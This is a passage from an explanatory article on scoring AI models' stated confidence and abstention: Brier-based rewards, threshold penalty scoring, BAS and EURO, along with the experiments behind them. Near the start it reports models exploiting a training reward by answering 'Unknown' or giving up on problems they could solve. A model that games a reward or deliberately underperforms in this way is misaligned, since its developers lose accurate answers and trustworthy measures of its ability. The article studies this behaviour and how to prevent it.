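| Correctness minus twice Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

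The results for HotpotQA match the theory well. Doubling the Brier penalty lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones, where an honest attempt is most likely to receive a negative reward. By the end of training, a model that exploited its reward might simply reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The results in the other columns are less consistent. With the doubled penalty, the model gave up on almost all the DeepMath problems, including the easy ones. It kept trying on the hard BigMath problems, although its success rate was so low that giving up would have earned a higher expected reward on many of them. The mathematics shows which rewards a model could exploit, but not whether the model will learn to exploit them in a particular training run.

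Reducing the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size prevented the problem in these experiments. The resulting reward can still be exploited in theory, but only at confidences below 1/203, so a developer can prevent this by disallowing lower values.

### Points for answering and abstaining

Penalty scoring doesn't need a stated confidence. It judges only whether the model answers and whether the answer is right. The evaluator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and awards these points:

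- a right answer earns 1 − t
- a wrong answer earns −t
- an abstention earns 0

An answer with probability p of being right scores p − t on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. This is RiskEval's rule with all points multiplied by 1 − t.

Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes two changes for language models: writing the threshold and the points into each prompt, and adding them to established benchmarks instead of building new tests for made-up answers. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model and a bold one are each right for some penalties, so a ranking mostly reflects which penalty the evaluator had in mind. If it does, one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula,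 t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

The average score over a test is

share of items answered × (accuracy on those items − t)

A model that abstains on every request always scores 0, whatever the mix of requests. A model scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the requests it answers exceeds t. The example model answered 74 of 100 requests and got 52 right, or 70 percent. If it behaved the same way at every threshold, it would score 0.15 at a threshold of 0.50, −0.035 at 0.75 and −0.146 at 0.90. It should answer less often at the two higher thresholds, and a test at only one threshold wouldn't show whether it can adjust how often it answers.

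Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at each of four thresholds: 0, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. In each prompt, they told the model how much credit an abstention would earn. They awarded t points for abstaining and 0 for an error, which is the rule above with t added to every outcome. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.90 all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. This means that fewer than 75 percent of their attempted answers were right at the 0.75 threshold, and fewer than 90 percent at 0.90.

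In RiskEval, by contrast, models kept answering almost every question, possibly because they had to work out the threshold themselves. The two experiments also used different models and questions, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the difference.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score affects which methods a developer would adopt. They had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With ordinary prompts, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the points, the method improved every model's score at every threshold. The result at a threshold of 0 is for a variant in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, because abstaining earns nothing there.

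Penalty scoring gives no extra credit for recognising that a request has no answer. In the 100-request example, the 18 proper refusals and the 8 needless ones all earn 0. This makes sense if users care only about the answers they receive, but an evaluator still needs the labels to check whether the model can tell answerable requests from unanswerable ones.

### Averaging over every threshold

A threshold sweep can also score stated confidence. Suppose a program shows a model's answer whenever its stated confidence c is at least a threshold t, and the evaluator averages the penalty score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer gets c − c²/2 and a wrong one gets −c²/2. Correctness minus Brier gives twice these points, so it is equivalent to a sweep that weights every threshold equally.

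The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, introduced, is also an average over thresholds, but it fixes the reward for a right answer at 1 and sets the penalty for a wrong one at t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.99, a wrong answer costs 99 points instead of 0.99, so high thresholds count for much more. The program shows the answer only at thresholds up to c, so the points for a right answer add up to

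∫₀ᶜ 1 dt = c

and those for a wrong answer to

−∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score at stated confidence c is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope in c, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected score is highest at c = p. This maximum rises with p, so deliberately giving a worse answer lowers it.

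Under BAS, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.50, −1.40 at 0.90 and −3.62 at 0.99, while a right answer scores at most 1. BAS also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 0.90 instead of 0.70 lowers the expected score by 0.13, and stating 0.50 lowers it by 0.05. Under correctness minus Brier, both mistakes lower it by 0.04.

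Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). A model that never answers scores 0. All 12 models scored above 0 on MedQA and below 0 on SimpleQA, so relying on any of these models' stated confidence for SimpleQA would be worse, on average over the thresholds, than not using the model at all.

The table shows two pairs of models that S and BAS treat differently.

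| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | S | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 0.194 | 0.681 | 0.06 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 0.202 | 0.688 | 0.06 | −1.26 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.738 | 0.03 | −5.06 |
| AIME | Mistral Small | 0.050 | 0.625 | 0.02 | −1.68 |

On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium are almost identical in accuracy, ECE and S. Llama assigned confidence very close to 1 to many more wrong answers than Mistral did, which hardly affects ECE but largely determines BAS. On AIME, GPT-4o has the higher S because it solved more problems, but its BAS is much lower.

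Wu and colleagues also recalibrated Llama's confidence with isotonic regression, as Gupta did for the support tickets. ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.681 to 0.015, which would triple S to about 0.19, and BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. A model with Llama's accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.194 on every question would also get a BAS of 0.02. The correction thus removed the harm from overconfidence, but the recalibrated confidence is hardly more useful than a constant, and a reader could not tell this from S.

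A different prompt achieved much of the same gain without calibration data. Llama's BAS rose to −0.25 when it listed three candidate answers with a probability for each and the evaluator used the most probable one. This prompt gave the highest BAS for all five models that Wu and colleagues tried it on, while the models' accuracy stayed about the same.

The BAS formula has a mixed record as a training reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* includes it under the name Brier-log Hybrid. The reward gives the model no incentive to fail, and on three of the four question sets, training with it produced about the same accuracy as training for correctness alone. On the easy DeepMath problems, however, it produced 33 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for correctness alone. Very large penalties for occasional confident errors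 may make training less stable, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish the cause.

### Utility relative to an oracle

Subramani and colleagues propose a score for a narrower task, which is to compare methods of estimating confidence for the same set of answers. Their expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO) compares a method with an oracle that trusts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. At threshold t it is

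EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × right answers trusted + t × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers]

The oracle gets 1, and a method that makes the wrong choice every time gets 0. Subramani and colleagues average EURO over all thresholds to get a single number, the area under its curve.

Their experiments show that the method with the lower calibration error can be the less useful one. They compared ways of estimating confidence in tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, and averaged the results over six models. A method based on kernel regression had a smooth ECE of 0.02 and a EURO area of 0.78. A classifier that used a condensed version of the model's internal activity had a higher smooth ECE, at 0.06, but a larger EURO area, at 0.88. On a test of summarising scientific papers, the choice of method hardly mattered, as almost all had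 an area of 0.77 or 0.78.

EURO can't replace S for ranking models, because dividing by the oracle's result removes most of the effect of accuracy. A model that is right on one item in 100 gets a perfect EURO if its confidence picks out that item. The scale is also narrower than it looks, since a model that is right half the time gets an area of 0.75 by giving every item a confidence of 0.50.

Subramani helped develop an earlier measure, expected tool-calling utility, alongside the MICE method of estimating confidence. This measure is closer to penalty scoring. It rewards an agent for correct tool calls and penalises it for wrong ones, and the confidence determines whether the agent makes the call.

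Burns's Distributional Correctness Score uses the model's probabilities for every answer option, including "I don't know", rather than a single confidence value. Suppose two models both give the right option a probability of 0.60, but one gives the remaining 0.40 to a wrong option and the other gives it to "I don't know". Correctness minus Brier is the same for both, while Burns's score is higher for the second model, whose doubt is less likely to mislead anyone. Burns's score requires a fixed list of options and access to their probabilities, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than agents or free-text answers.

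### The flat and sorting models rescored

The replacement scores rank the sorting model, whose confidence identifies most of its errors, above the flat model, which always reports a confidence of 0.70. S ranked the flat model slightly higher.

| Score | Flat | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Penalty score, threshold 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty score, threshold 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
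| Penalty score, threshold 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| EURO area | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The penalty scores assume that each model answers only when its confidence reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, both models answer every question and tie. At 0.50, the sorting model withholds its low-confidence answers. At 0.80, the flat model withholds all its answers, while the sorting model gives its high-confidence ones.

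Replacing every confidence with the overall success rate would raise the sorting model's S, but it would lower the model's score from 0.58 to 0.49 under correctness minus Brier and from 0.50 to 0.34 under BAS.

### What these scores assume

Each of these scores depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which evaluators rarely know. Correctness minus Brier and BAS avoid picking one threshold by averaging over all of them, but the weights in that average can decide the ranking. Suppose one model always reports 0.80 and is right 80 percent of the time. Another reports 0.98 on half the items and 0.40 on the rest, and is right at those rates, for an overall accuracy of 0.69. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first model scores higher on correctness minus Brier, 0.64 to 0.56, but the second scores higher on BAS, 0.50 to 0.48, because BAS gives more weight to uses that require near certainty.

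An evaluator who knows the intended use can set the weights to match. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of BAS that put more weight on high thresholds. The ranking of the three models did not change on any of the three tests, but the scores changed a lot. GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61 with the heavier weighting.

Because the penalty in BAS is unlimited, a single wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would make the score minus infinity. Wu and colleagues therefore cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the penalty for an error to 8.2 points. On a small test like AIME, with 60 problems, each error at the cap still lowers the average by 0.14. The cap is arbitrary but affects the results. If a model is wrong with a confidence of 1 on 30 percent of items, raising the cap to 0.99999 would lower its score by another 0.69.

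Bounded penalties avoid this but barely distinguish high confidence from near certainty. Under correctness minus Brier, the penalty for an error is 0.98 at a confidence of 0.99 and almost exactly 1 at 0.9999, although the higher confidence implies an error rate 100 times lower. Squaring also leaves small calibration errors almost unpenalized. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 that always reports 0.80 loses only 0.01 for its overconfidence, compared with 0.07 under S.

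Like the Brier score, these averages are also harder to interpret than a gap in percentage points. A calibrated model with the same confidence on every item has a correctness-minus-Brier score of A², where A is its accuracy, so one way to interpret a score is to take its square root. The sorting model's 0.58 is about what a calibrated model would score with 76 percent accuracy and confidence that doesn't distinguish right actions from wrong ones. That comparison doesn't show a developer whether to work on accuracy, calibration or discrimination, so the three parts of the score need to appear next to the total.
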